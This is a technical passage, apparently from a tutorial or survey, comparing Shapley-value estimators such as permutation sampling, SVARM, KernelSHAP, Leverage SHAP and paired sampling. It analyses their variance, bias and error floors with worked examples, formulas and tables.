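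Strong interactions worsen permutation sampling more than MSR, which is noisy even without them. The benchmark of Fumagalli and colleagues is consistent with this. At equal budgets, MSR's mean squared error was about 200 times that of permutation sampling on tabular breast-cancer data, but only 1.2 times on a language model applied to film reviews, where high-order interactions carried more weight. The breast-cancer data also had more features (30 versus 14), so interactions may not explain the whole difference.

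Reusing samples has also given disappointing results in data valuation, where the "features" are training examples. Group testing uses each output for many examples, and in theory it needs fewer evaluations than permutation sampling by a factor of n. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023) improves group testing further but cites experiments in which even the improved version was not significantly more accurate than permutation sampling. It attributes this to permutation sampling drawing marginal contributions directly, which greatly reduces the variance when there are few players.

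### Separating the coalitions by size

In *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023) reduce the noise of single outputs without going back to differences. They write the Shapley value of feature i as the average output with the feature minus the average output without it, both under the Shapley weights. Their algorithm, SVARM, estimates the two averages from separate draws. In each round, it draws one coalition to update the first average for every feature inside it, then another to update the second average for every feature outside it.

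Because SVARM divides each sum by the number of outputs that went into it, a constant added to v shifts both averages equally and cancels in every run. What remains is the variance of the outputs around their averages, σ₊² with the feature and σ₋² without it. After a warm-up of 2n evaluations, Kolpaczki and colleagues bound the variance of an estimate by

2Hₙ (σ₊² + σ₋²) / (m − 2n)

where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The corresponding figure for permutation sampling is (n + 1)σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a marginal contribution. With 100 features, 2Hₙ is about 10 and n + 1 is 101. At large budgets, SVARM's bound is therefore lower if σ₊² + σ₋² is less than about ten times σ². In an additive model this cannot happen unless both sides are zero, because σ² is zero. For a feature inside a strong interaction it can easily happen.

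Kolpaczki and colleagues stress that their bound grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas the bound for permutation sampling grows in proportion to n. This comparison treats σ² as a constant, which is often too pessimistic. If v lies between 0 and 1 and adding a feature never lowers it, the contributions within one order add up to at most 1, and so do their squares. The average σ² is then at most 1/n, which cancels the factor of n in the permutation sampling bound.

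Stratified SVARM goes further by keeping a separate average for every coalition size, with and without each feature. It evaluates all coalitions of sizes 1, n − 1 and n exactly and samples the other sizes. Every sampled output updates one average for each of the n features. The method requires more bookkeeping and a longer warm-up, which takes 97 evaluations with 14 features.

Stratifying by coalition size removes the variance between sizes. If the output depends only on how many features are present, this removes all the variance, however strong the interactions are. For example, with ten features and v(S) = |S|², every pair has an interaction of size 2. A feature's contribution ranges from 1 to 19 depending on its position in the order, so permutation sampling has a variance of 33 per order. Stratified SVARM is exact after its warm-up because all coalitions of the same size have the same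 output.

The variance that depends on which features are present, at a given size, remains. Consider a single interaction of order k among many features. When a fraction q of the other features is present, the k − 1 partners of a member are all present with a probability of about qᵏ⁻¹. Stratifying removes the variation of this probability with q, but not the randomness at a fixed q. If every size gets the same number of samples, the share of the variance removed is

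(k − 1)/(2k − 1)

Stratifying samples by coalition size removes a third of the variance caused by a pairwise interaction, 40% for a three-way interaction, and never more than half for any order. In SVARM's averages, the additive effect of another feature also remains as noise, with two thirds of its original variance.

Permutation sampling can also be stratified by a feature's position in the order. *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues, 2017) does this and gives more samples to the positions where contributions vary most. It reports gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% at best. The average is close to the one-third gain calculated for a pair, while the highest gains suggest that in some games coalition size determines most of the contribution.

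In experiments by Kolpaczki and colleagues, the stratified version of SVARM usually outperformed the plain version on artificial games. They also tested it on a film-review classifier, an image classifier and a boosted-tree model of incomes, each with 14 features so that they could compute the exact values. On these models, it clearly outperformed unbiased KernelSHAP. Sampling without replacement improved it further, but the algorithm must then store the coalitions it has already drawn.

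A fixed grid resembles stratifying but can introduce bias. Mitchell and colleagues include an estimator that averages h(p), a feature's mean contribution when each other feature is present with probability p. It samples at evenly spaced values of p and combines the results with the trapezoid rule. For feature 1 in the running example, h(p) = 1 + 6p², and the grid 0, 1/2, 1 gives 3.25 instead of 3. Drawing more coalitions at these three points does not reduce this bias of 0.25. The bias comes entirely from the interaction of order 3, because without interactions beyond pairs h is a straight line and the trapezoid rule is exact. Using ten intervals reduces the bias to 0.01, and drawing p at random within each interval removes it.

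### How fast the variance falls

With independent draws, the variance of each unbiased estimator above falls in proportion to 1/m. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many draws, and one more correct decimal digit takes a hundred times as many. The choice of estimator and the interactions in v determine only the constant of proportionality.

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes two ways to find how many feature orders permutation sampling needs to guarantee a given accuracy. Chebyshev's inequality uses the variance of the marginal contributions, and Hoeffding's inequality uses their range. In the running example, the variance is 8 and the range is 6. To estimate feature 1's value to within 0.5 with 95% probability, Chebyshev's inequality requires 640 orders and Hoeffding's requires 266. A normal approximation suggests that about 123 are enough. In practice,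 neither the variance nor the range is known in advance, but one can estimate the variance from the sampled contributions.

Choosing the orders more evenly can reduce error faster than random sampling does. Mitchell and colleagues use kernel herding, which picks each new order to be unlike those already chosen. Under certain conditions, its error after t orders is proportional to 1/t, compared with 1/√t for random orders. The selection takes time proportional to t², so it is worthwhile only if evaluating the model is slow. Pairing each order with its reverse is a simpler way to spread out the sample.

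Without such measures, high-order interactions require many model evaluations. Estimating a share of an order-10 interaction to within 10% takes 900 feature orderings, or 90,900 evaluations for a model with 100 features. Estimating it to within 1% would take about nine million evaluations.

Much of this sampling is needed because the estimator ignores what it could already infer about v from earlier samples. In the additive game 3·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3, a linear function fitted to the empty coalition and the three single features gives the exact Shapley values after four evaluations. Unbiased KernelSHAP needs about 2,600 sampled coalitions to reduce the standard deviation for feature 1 to 0.1, although the game has only eight different coalitions.

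## When and why do linear estimators stop improving?

KernelSHAP fits a linear function to v even if the model isn't linear. If interactions are strong, no linear function reproduces v, so the fitted function's predictions of v stop improving at some nonzero error. KernelSHAP's estimates of the Shapley values still keep improving. Some other linear methods have an error floor if we read their coefficients as Shapley values.

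### Shapley values as a linear fit

Charnes and colleagues showed in 1988 that the Shapley values are the coefficients of a particular linear fit to v, and Witter and colleagues trace the regression estimators back to this result. The Shapley values are the numbers β₁, …, βₙ that minimise

Σ w(S) · [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ βᵢ ]²

The inner sum covers the features in S, and the outer sum covers all coalitions except the empty and the full one. The βᵢ must also add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the full coalition. For a coalition of size s, the weight is

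w(S) = 1 / C(n − 2, s − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, write the weights in this form. Covert and Lee use weights that are smaller by a factor of n, which leaves the solution unchanged.

With ten features, a coalition of size 1 or 9 has a weight of 1, and a coalition of size 5 has a weight of 1/70. The ten coalitions of size 1 have more total weight (10) than the 252 coalitions of size 5 (3.6).

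With three features, all six coalitions have a weight of 1. For the running example, v = x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3, the best fit is 3·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3:

| Coalition | v | Shapley fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| {2} or {3} | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The fit has to reach 7 for the full coalition. The interaction is inactive in the six coalitions between the empty and the full one, so the fitted function is too high for all six.

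KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, replaces the sum over all coalitions with a sum over a sample. It draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to w(S) and weights each draw equally. Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter proposed in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), solves the same problem but samples coalitions by their leverage scores. A leverage score measures how strongly a single data point can pull a regression towards itself. In this regression, a coalition's score is 1/C(n, s), so sampling by leverage draws every size equally often. Leverage SHAP then reweights the draws to match w(S). With 100 features, KernelSHAP takes about 20% of its draws from coalitions of size 1 or 99, and Leverage SHAP takes about 2%.

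### How residuals become noise

To see where the sampling error comes from, we split v into the Shapley fit and its residual r:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ φᵢ + r(S)

where the sum covers the features in S. The coefficients of a least-squares fit depend linearly on the outputs, so we can fit the two parts separately and add the results. The linear part gives exactly φ once the sampled coalitions determine a unique fit. The error therefore comes entirely from the residuals:

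φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ = Σ gᵢ(Sⱼ) · r(Sⱼ)

The sum is over the sampled coalitions Sⱼ, and the factors gᵢ depend on the whole sample but not on v. If v is linear, every residual is zero and so is the error. Otherwise, interactions act like measurement noise in an ordinary regression, except that the randomness comes from which coalitions are sampled. Evaluating the same coalition again gives the same residual.

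In the running example, two sampled coalitions are enough for a fit, because the required total of 7 supplies a third equation. The two must not be complements of each other. For instance, {1} and {2, 3} both provide information about feature 1 but none about how to divide the rest between features 2 and 3. This leaves 12 possible pairs of coalitions:

| Pairs of coalitions | Number of pairs | Estimates for feature 1 | Variance |
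|---|---|---|---|
| one contains the other, such as {1} and {1, 2} | 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7, 7 | 8 |
| both of size 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 7 | 8 |
| both of size 2 | 3 | −5, 7, 7 | 32 |

If we choose one of the 12 pairs at random, the estimate for feature 1 averages 3, the exact Shapley value, and has a variance of 14. The six pairs in which one coalition contains the other reproduce permutation sampling. For example, adding the features in the order 1, 2, 3 also evaluates {1} and {1, 2}. Without the interaction, v equals x1, and all 12 fits give estimates of exactly 1, 0 and 0.

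For large samples, the factors gᵢ approach a simple form, and KernelSHAP's error is approximately

φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ ≈ average of 2H · (xᵢ − s/n) · r(S)

The multipliers, including H, are those of unbiased KernelSHAP, which applies them to the whole output v(S) instead of the residual. Summed over all features, KernelSHAP's expected squared error after m draws is about

(2H/m) · Σ (mean squared residual of the coalitions of size s)

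where the sum runs over the sizes from 1 to n − 1. In the running example, 2H is 3 and the mean squared residuals are 4 and 16, so the total is 60/m, or 20/m for each feature.

Unbiased KernelSHAP has a variance of only 0.6/m for feature 1 in this game. Regression does worse because the sampled outputs are all 0 or 1 while the residuals are −2 or −4. Regression reduces the variance only if the residuals are smaller than the outputs, as they usually are for real models.

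Adding seven features that have no effect makes the example more typical. With 1,100 evaluations, KernelSHAP's standard deviation is then about 0.20 for feature 1 and 0.15 for each feature that has no effect, compared with 0.11 and 0.24 for unbiased KernelSHAP, and 0.28 and 0 for permutation sampling. Summed over the ten features, KernelSHAP's variance is about two thirds of the unbiased version's, but still slightly higher than permutation sampling's. Both versions of KernelSHAP spread noise from the interaction over features that are not part of it.

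### A small bias at small budgets

The fits through two coalitions average exactly 3, but regression is slightly biased in general because the factors gᵢ for one coalition depend on which other coalitions are in the sample. Averaged over many samples, these factors can give some coalition sizes a little too much influence and others too little.

With four features, the exact Shapley value gives coalition sizes 1, 2 and 3 a third of the influence each. If KernelSHAP fits three draws, and we keep only the samples that determine a unique fit, size 2 has 31.4% of the influence on average, and sizes 1 and 3 have 34.3% each. This shift can't happen with three features, where sizes 1 and 2 always have half the influence each. These sizes are complementary, and because the total is fixed, evaluating a coalition provides the same kind of information as evaluating its complement.

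Adding a single feature with no effect to the running example biases the estimates. In fits through three draws, the estimate for feature 1 averages 3.014 instead of 3, and the estimate for the added feature averages −0.043 instead of 0. This bias is tiny compared with the standard deviation of feature 1's estimate, which is 3.8, and it disappears as the sample grows, in line with the negligible bias that Covert and Lee measured.

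Pair interactions alone do not cause this bias. Their contribution changes linearly with coalition size, so equal excess influence at sizes s and n − s cancels out. Interactions of order 3 or higher do not have this property.

### What Leverage SHAP guarantees

Musco and Witter proved a bound for Leverage SHAP that makes the role of the residuals explicit. It concerns the weighted sum of squared residuals over all coalitions,

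R = Σ w(S) · r(S)²

As Fumagalli and colleagues restate the result in *PolySHAP*, suppose the number of draws is at least a constant times

n · log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

Then, with probability 1 − δ, the sampled fit's weighted squared error over all coalitions is at most (1 + ε) · R, where R is the error of the exact Shapley fit, which is the best fit.

This bound on the fit also limits the error of the attributions. If we move the coefficients away from the Shapley values by a vector e whose entries sum to zero, the weighted squared error rises by exactly (n − 1) · ‖e‖². The guarantee therefore implies

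‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ ε · R / (n − 1)

In the running example, R is 60, so with ε = 0.1 the squared error summed over the three features is at most 3.

Once the budget is large enough, the required ε is roughly proportional to n/m, so the bound is proportional to R/m. For independent draws, the expected squared error itself is about R/m at large budgets. In the ten-feature version of the example, R is 270 and the corresponding value for KernelSHAP is 311, so Leverage SHAP has about 13% less squared error. The difference arises because KernelSHAP oversamples the extreme sizes.

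The guarantee does not specify the constant and does not apply below about n · log n draws. Lowering the failure probability δ also requires more draws, since halving δ doubles the second term. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* notes that comparable bounds for KernelSHAP itself had "remained elusive" when Leverage SHAP and unbiased KernelSHAP already had guarantees.

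### The ceiling on predicting v

KernelSHAP's mean squared error is proportional to R/m, so its root mean square error falls in proportion to 1/√m, regardless of how strong the interactions are. If all residuals double, KernelSHAP needs four times as many evaluations to reach the same accuracy. However, the fitted function can predict v only up to a fixed accuracy, no matter how many evaluations are used.

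The usual measure of this accuracy is R² (which is unrelated to the R above), the share of the variance of v over coalitions that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − (mean squared residual) / (variance of v)

Suppose v is 1 if k particular features are all present and 0 otherwise. If all coalitions count equally, the Fourier expansion of v has 2ᵏ − 1 terms besides the constant. All of them have the same squared weight, and k of them have order 1. A linear function can reproduce only these k terms, so its R² is at most

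k / (2ᵏ − 1)

| Features that must all be present | Highest possible R² of a linear function |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.01 |

The ceiling for the running example is 0.54. It is higher than the 0.43 for a pure interaction of order 3 because feature 1 also has its own effect.

Saunshi and colleagues gave the same account in 2022 for linear datamodels, which predict a trained model's output on a test example from the list of its training examples. The training examples take the place of features, and a linear datamodel cannot reproduce the squared Fourier weight at orders 2 and above.

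They also showed that one can estimate the ceiling without fitting a linear function. We draw a random coalition, copy it, and redraw each feature of the copy with probability 1 − ρ. Over many such pairs, the covariance of the two outputs is

ρ·W₁ + ρ²·W₂ + ρ³·W₃ + …

where Wₖ is the squared Fourier weight at order k. For small ρ, nearly all of the covariance comes from W₁. In the running example, ρ = 0.1 gives a covariance of 0.286. Dividing by 0.1 gives an estimate of 2.86 for W₁, compared with the true 2.69, and hence a ceiling of 0.58 instead of 0.54. However, the covariance is small, so measuring it accurately takes many pairs.

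Shapley estimates can be accurate even when R² is low. The exact Shapley fit in the running example has residuals of −2 for three of the eight coalitions and −4 for another three, so its mean squared residual is 7.5. The variance of v is only 4.94, which makes R² equal to −0.52. Predicting the average output for every coalition would give an R² of 0, so correct Shapley values can predict v worse than a constant does. This happens because the Shapley fit must match the full coalition exactly, while R² weights all coalitions equally.

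### Linear methods with a real floor

A linear method has an error floor if its coefficients converge to something other than the Shapley values. One cause is using the wrong weights. If all coalitions are weighted equally and the coefficients are not required to sum to a fixed total, they converge to the Banzhaf values. Feature 1 of the running example then gets 2.5 instead of its Shapley value of 3.

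The equal-weight and Shapley fits differ here only in how they handle the empty and full coalitions, since both weight the other six coalitions equally. The Shapley fit must match the empty and full coalitions exactly, while the equal-weight fit treats them like any others. Imposing the required total on the equal-weight fit would therefore remove the floor, but only because there are three features.

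When seven features that have no effect are added, the equal-weight fit with the required total converges to 2.65 for feature 1, 1.65 for features 2 and 3, and 0.15 for each added feature. The estimates add up to 7 in every run, as Shapley values should, so checking their sum would not reveal the error.

LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) also fits a linear function but gives more weight to coalitions close to the original input. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) describes these weights as exponential, so they fall quickly as more features are masked. In a simplified version where each masked feature halves the weight, the weighting is equivalent to keeping each feature independently with probability 2/3. Each coefficient is then the feature's average marginal contribution at that probability, which is 1 + 6·(2/3)² = 3.67 for feature 1 and 2.67 for each of the other two.

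These coefficients add up to 9 instead of 7. As the weights concentrate further on the original input, the coefficients approach 7, 6 and 6, because removing any one feature switches off the whole interaction. They correctly describe how the model behaves near the original input, but they would not become Shapley values even with unlimited samples.

Shrinkage also creates floors. A lasso fit adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, which pulls them towards zero and sets small ones to exactly zero. If we fit the running example with equal weights on all coalitions and add 0.25 times this sum to the mean squared error, the penalty lowers each coefficient by 0.5, and the fit converges to 2, 1 and 1. A ridge fit instead penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrinks them all by the same factor. With a penalty of 1/16 times that sum, the fit converges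 to 2, 1.2 and 1.2.

The floor exists only if the penalty stays fixed relative to the mean squared error. When software adds a fixed penalty to the sum of squared errors, the penalty's influence shrinks as the sample grows. Cross-validation, which selects the penalty whose fitted model best predicts held-out evaluations, also tends to yield smaller penalties for larger samples.

Shapley estimators can also use penalties themselves. Covert and Lee note that the SHAP software package allows a lasso penalty in KernelSHAP. In *SIM-Shapley*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) replace the single regression with a series of small ones, average their results with a fixed momentum, and add a ridge penalty to keep the small regressions stable. Their method cut computing time by up to 85%, and they consider any bias empirically negligible. However, their convergence theorem implies a trade-off between speed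 and bias that depends on the penalty and the momentum.

Fan and colleagues checked their estimates by correlating them with a baseline, and the average correlations for global explanations were between 0.95 and 0.997. But correlation doesn't show the main effect of a ridge penalty. When the attributions must add up to a fixed total and the sample is large, the penalty shrinks each one's distance from an equal share by the same factor. In the running example, a factor of 0.8 changes 3, 2 and 2 into 2.87, 2.07 and 2.07, and the correlation between the two sets of values is exactly 1.

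### Reading an error curve

To tell a floor from slow improvement, we can plot the mean squared error against the budget with logarithmic scales on both axes. An error of V/m gives a straight line with a slope of −1, so ten times the budget gives a tenth of the squared error. A floor adds a constant b², and the curve

b² + V/m

bends towards the horizontal once m exceeds V/b². With ordinary axes, both curves look flat after a while.

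For feature 1 of the running example, the large-sample formulas give a squared error of 20/m for KernelSHAP. For the equal-weight fit without a required total, measured against the Shapley value, they give 0.25 + 9/m:

| Draws | KernelSHAP | Equal-weight fit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.259 |
| 10,000 | 0.0020 | 0.2509 |

With fewer than 44 draws, the equal-weight fit is more accurate even though it estimates the wrong quantity, because its variance is lower. It would therefore look better in a benchmark that stops at 20 draws. The benchmark of Witter and colleagues runs from 10 to 640 evaluations per feature. Over that range, an estimator's squared error should fall about 64-fold if it is all variance, and a much smaller reduction would suggest a floor on the error.

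The curve may start steeper than −1, since a regression is unstable until the sample clearly determines a unique fit. It may also steepen at the end if the software samples without replacement, because KernelSHAP's error reaches zero once the sample includes every coalition.

Drawing the curve requires the exact Shapley values or a long run of an unbiased estimator such as permutation sampling. The spread between repeated runs is not a substitute, because for the equal-weight fit it shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, just as it does for KernelSHAP, while its runs converge on 2.5.

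### How much linear surrogates explain in language models

Kang and colleagues measured how well linear functions predict the outputs of language models when parts of the input are masked. They tested DistilBERT, a small classifier, on film reviews, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on two question-answering data sets, HotpotQA and DROP. The features were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two data sets. They computed R² on 10,000 random coalitions per input.

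For comparison, they fitted their own surrogate, SPEX, which searches for a small number of large Fourier terms of any order. The table shows the average R² for selected input lengths. The linear fit is the ridge regression on uniformly drawn coalitions that they used for Banzhaf values.

| Task and input length | Linear fit | SPEX | KernelSHAP's coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
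| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | −0.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.23 |

A lack of samples explains little of the linear fit's low R² values. Inputs with up to 11 features have at most 2,048 different coalitions, and Kang and colleagues used 16,128 evaluations for them. For the longest reviews, they used about 43,000 evaluations, or between 21 and 42 per feature. With n features and m evaluations, a least-squares fit loses roughly n/m of the unexplained variance to sampling error. That is only one or two percentage points of R² here, so the linear fits are close to the best R² they could reach with more samples.

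The ceilings fall with input length for film reviews but rise with it for the two question-answering tasks. The short HotpotQA inputs are the clearest case of strong interactions. People can answer each question from at most three sentences, but they often need to combine them. If the output depended only on whether three sentences were all present, the ceiling would be 0.43, which is near the measured 0.38.

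Kang and colleagues also fitted polynomials with all interactions up to order 2, 3 and 4 to these short inputs. R² rose from 0.38 to 0.63, 0.77 and 0.84, respectively. Because a uniformly weighted polynomial of order k reproduces the Fourier terms up to order k, each increase in R² is roughly the share of variance due to interactions of that order. Pairs account for about 25% of the variance, three-way interactions for 14% and four-way interactions for 7%. For film reviews of similar length, adding pairs alone raised R² from 0.84 to 0.96.

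The negative values in the last column are weak evidence about how well KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, since even exact Shapley values can have a negative R². Kang and colleagues likewise find the result unsurprising, because Shapley values are designed to add up to the full output rather than to predict outputs for random coalitions. Sampling error may also contribute to the value of −17.31 for the longest reviews, but R² alone is not enough to determine how much.

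Comparing surrogates at several budgets makes it easier to judge whether a linear one has reached its ceiling. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared a lasso fit with ProxySPEX, a surrogate based on decision trees, on the same three tasks and an image-captioning task. They used budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 times n · log₂ n. The lasso's R² levelled off as the budget grew, while that of ProxySPEX continued to rise. On average, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% better than the linear methods.

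A linear fit near its ceiling should plateau like this. With 256 features, the budgets correspond to 16 to 64 evaluations per feature. If the linear ceiling is 0.6, a least-squares fit at the smallest budget is only about 2.5 percentage points below it, so quadrupling the budget can gain no more than that. SPEX, which needs many more evaluations, was competitive with the lasso only at the larger budgets. A linear surrogate can therefore predict better at small budgets even if its ceiling is low.

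The ceiling also affects which features a surrogate selects. Butler and colleagues used each surrogate to choose features whose joint removal should change the output most. Removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than removing those of linear methods. Two features that can replace each other may both have small linear coefficients, even though removing both changes the output a lot.

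Sparse linear surrogates were already in use for language models. For example, ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) fits a lasso to attribute generated text to parts of the context. Such methods can still be useful despite the measured ceilings, because a linear function explained most of the variance for film reviews of every length. But all of these comparisons used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and averaged over inputs. The ceiling for a particular model and input can be much higher or lower than these averages.

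## What do paired sampling and polynomial regression remove from the error?

KernelSHAP's sampling error comes entirely from the residuals of its linear fit, so two methods can reduce it without more evaluations. Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, which cancels part of the residuals. Polynomial regression adds interaction terms to the fitted function, which makes the residuals smaller. The two methods remove much of the same error, because v splits into two parts and only one of them affects the Shapley values.

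### The odd and even parts of v

Let Sᶜ be the complement of S, meaning all the features that S lacks. Every value function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when we swap a coalition for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same:

odd(S) = [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] / 2

even(S) = [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)] / 2

For the running example, v = x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3, the eight coalitions form four pairs:

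| S | Sᶜ | v(S) | v(Sᶜ) | odd(S) | even(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | none | 7 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| {1} | {2, 3} | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1, 2} | {3} | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1, 3} | {2} | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value depends only on the odd part of v. Suppose that, in some order of the features, P is the set before i and Q is the set after it. Then i contributes v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) in this order and v(Q ∪ {i}) − v(Q) in the reversed order. Q ∪ {i} is the complement of P, and Q is the complement of P ∪ {i}, so if v is even, the second contribution equals v(P) − v(P ∪ {i}) and cancels the first. Each feature's contributions therefore average to zero over all orders when v is even. Since Shapley values are linear in v, the even part of any v adds nothing to them.

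In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli and colleagues prove the same result by pairing coalitions and connect it to the Fourier expansion. When a coalition is replaced by its complement, the sign function for a set T changes sign if T has an odd number of members and stays the same otherwise. The odd part of v therefore consists of the Fourier terms of odd order. An odd-order sign function goes from +1 at the empty coalition to −1 at the full one, and the members of T share this change of −2 equally. In the running example, the function for {1} has a weight of −1.25 and the one for {1, 2, 3} has a weight of −0.75. Feature 1 gets its Banzhaf value of 2.5 from the first and 0.5 from the second, for a total of 3.

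Pair interactions still affect Shapley values, because a product of two indicators has both an odd and an even part. The odd part of x1·x2 is (x1 + x2 − 1)/2, a linear function that gives each feature half the credit for the interaction. The even part contributes nothing to the Shapley values, but it adds noise to an estimator that samples coalitions at random.

### An order and its reverse

Permutation sampling can use the cancellation directly by pairing each random order with its reverse. For feature i, the even part contributes opposite amounts in the two orders, and the odd part contributes the same amount in both. Averaging over the two orders therefore leaves exactly the odd part's contribution.

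In the running example, the order 1, 2, 3 credits the interaction's 6 to feature 3, and the reversed order credits it to feature 1. The average of the two attributions is (4, 0, 3). With feature 3 in the middle, the average is (4, 3, 0), and with feature 1 in the middle, it is (1, 3, 3). These three results are equally likely and average to the exact (3, 2, 2), and the estimate for feature 1 has a variance of 2. Averaging two independent orders takes the same number of evaluations but gives that estimate a variance of 4.

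The gain is smaller for interactions of higher order. Each member of an interaction of order k and size c arrives last with probability 1/k in the first order and with probability 1/k in the reverse, but never in both. Its average is therefore c/2 with probability 2/k and zero otherwise, which gives the variances

- two independent orders: c²(k − 1) / (2k²)
- an order and its reverse: c²(k − 2) / (2k²)

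For an interaction of order k, reversal removes 1/(k − 1) of the variance. That is all of it for a two-way interaction, half for a three-way interaction, a third at order 4 and a ninth at order 10.

### Why pairing makes KernelSHAP more accurate

In a regression, suppose the sample contains both S and Sᶜ with equal weights, and let g be the fitted function. If we split both v and g into odd and even parts, the squared errors of the pair add up to

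2·[odd error at S]² + 2·[even error at S]²

The products of odd and even errors have opposite signs at S and Sᶜ, so they cancel. The regression therefore splits into separate fits for the odd and even parts. Fumagalli and colleagues prove this for any weights, including the Shapley weights, that depend only on coalition size and are the same for sizes s and n − s.

For a linear function, the even part is just a constant, since every coefficient counts in exactly one of the two coalitions. KernelSHAP fixes that constant by matching v at the empty and full coalitions, so the coefficients depend only on the odd part. Each pair provides one equation:

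sum of the βᵢ in S = ½ · [v(N) − v(∅) + v(S) − v(Sᶜ)]

In the running example, the pair {1} and {2, 3} gives β₁ = ½·(7 + 1 − 0) = 4. The other two pairs give β₂ = 3 and β₃ = 3. Any two of these equations determine a fit, because the coefficients must add up to 7:

| Pairs in the sample | Estimates |
|---|---|
| {1} and {2, 3}; {2} and {1, 3} | (4, 3, 0) |
| {1} and {2, 3}; {3} and {1, 2} | (4, 0, 3) |
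| {2} and {1, 3}; {3} and {1, 2} | (1, 3, 3) |

These are the same three results as for an order and its reverse, which evaluate these same coalitions when there are three features. They average to (3, 2, 2), and the variance for feature 1 is again 2. If we instead choose four of the six coalitions at random without pairing them, the variance is 3.15.

If a pairwise interaction replaces the three-way one, so that v = x1 + 6·x1·x2, all three designs return the exact Shapley values (4, 3, 0). Without pairing, a fit through {1} and {2} would give (1, 0, 6), crediting most of the output to feature 3, which has no effect. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired sampling is exact for both KernelSHAP and permutation sampling whenever v has no interactions above order 2. For KernelSHAP, this follows from the split into even and odd parts. The odd part of such a function is linear, so a linear fit recovers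 it exactly once the sampled pairs determine a unique solution.

When there are higher-order interactions, pairing removes the noise caused by the even part of the residuals but not by the odd part. In the running example, the residuals of the Shapley fit are −2 for coalitions of size 1 and −4 for those of size 2. Their even part is −3 everywhere and their odd part is 1 or −1, so the even part accounts for nine tenths of the mean squared residual. In large samples, pairing lowers KernelSHAP's variance per feature from 20/m to 4/m.

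The reduction is also fivefold when we add seven features that have no effect on the output. With 1,100 evaluations, the standard deviations are:

| | Feature 1 | Each feature without effect | Sum of all ten variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.28 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Permutation sampling with reversed orders | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 |

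With pairing, KernelSHAP has about half the total error of permutation sampling with reversed orders. Mayer and Wüthrich reach a similar conclusion from their formulas for large samples. Permutation sampling has smaller errors for the same number of samples, but each of its samples is a whole order, so KernelSHAP may be preferable for the same number of evaluations.

Permutation sampling still has one advantage over paired KernelSHAP. If a feature takes part in no interaction above order 2, a permutation and its reverse give its exact Shapley value, however the other features interact. Paired KernelSHAP is exact only if the whole of v has no interactions above order 2, so noise from one group of interacting features affects the estimates for all the others. Mayer and Wüthrich call the property that paired KernelSHAP lacks "additive recovery". They recommend permutation sampling for finding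 which features form interacting clusters, and note that the covariances of its estimates help to identify the clusters.

### What pairing costs

Each pair requires two evaluations but gives the regression only one equation, so m evaluations provide m/2 independent rows. In large samples, KernelSHAP's variance is proportional to

- without pairing: (odd + even) / m
- with pairing: 2 · odd / m

where "odd" and "even" stand for the mean squares of the two parts of the residuals, weighted by their influence on the attribution. Pairing therefore helps if the even part is larger than the odd part and hurts if it is smaller. Permutation sampling follows the same rule, with the variances of the two parts' contributions in place of the residuals.

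Pairing increases the variance when v is a majority vote. Suppose v is 1 if at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. Exactly one coalition in each complementary pair has a majority, so v(S) + v(Sᶜ) is always 1 and the even part is constant. A feature contributes 1 only if it comes second in the order, and it also comes second in the reversed order. The reversed order therefore takes as many evaluations as a new order but gives the same result as the first. The variance of a feature's estimate is 2/9 after an order and its reverse, but 1/9 after two independent orders.

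For a single interaction that is active only when all its members are present, the even part always causes more of the variance than the odd part. The gap shrinks as the interaction's order rises, and for combinations of interactions, such as the majority vote, the odd part can cause more.

### Adding interaction terms to the fit

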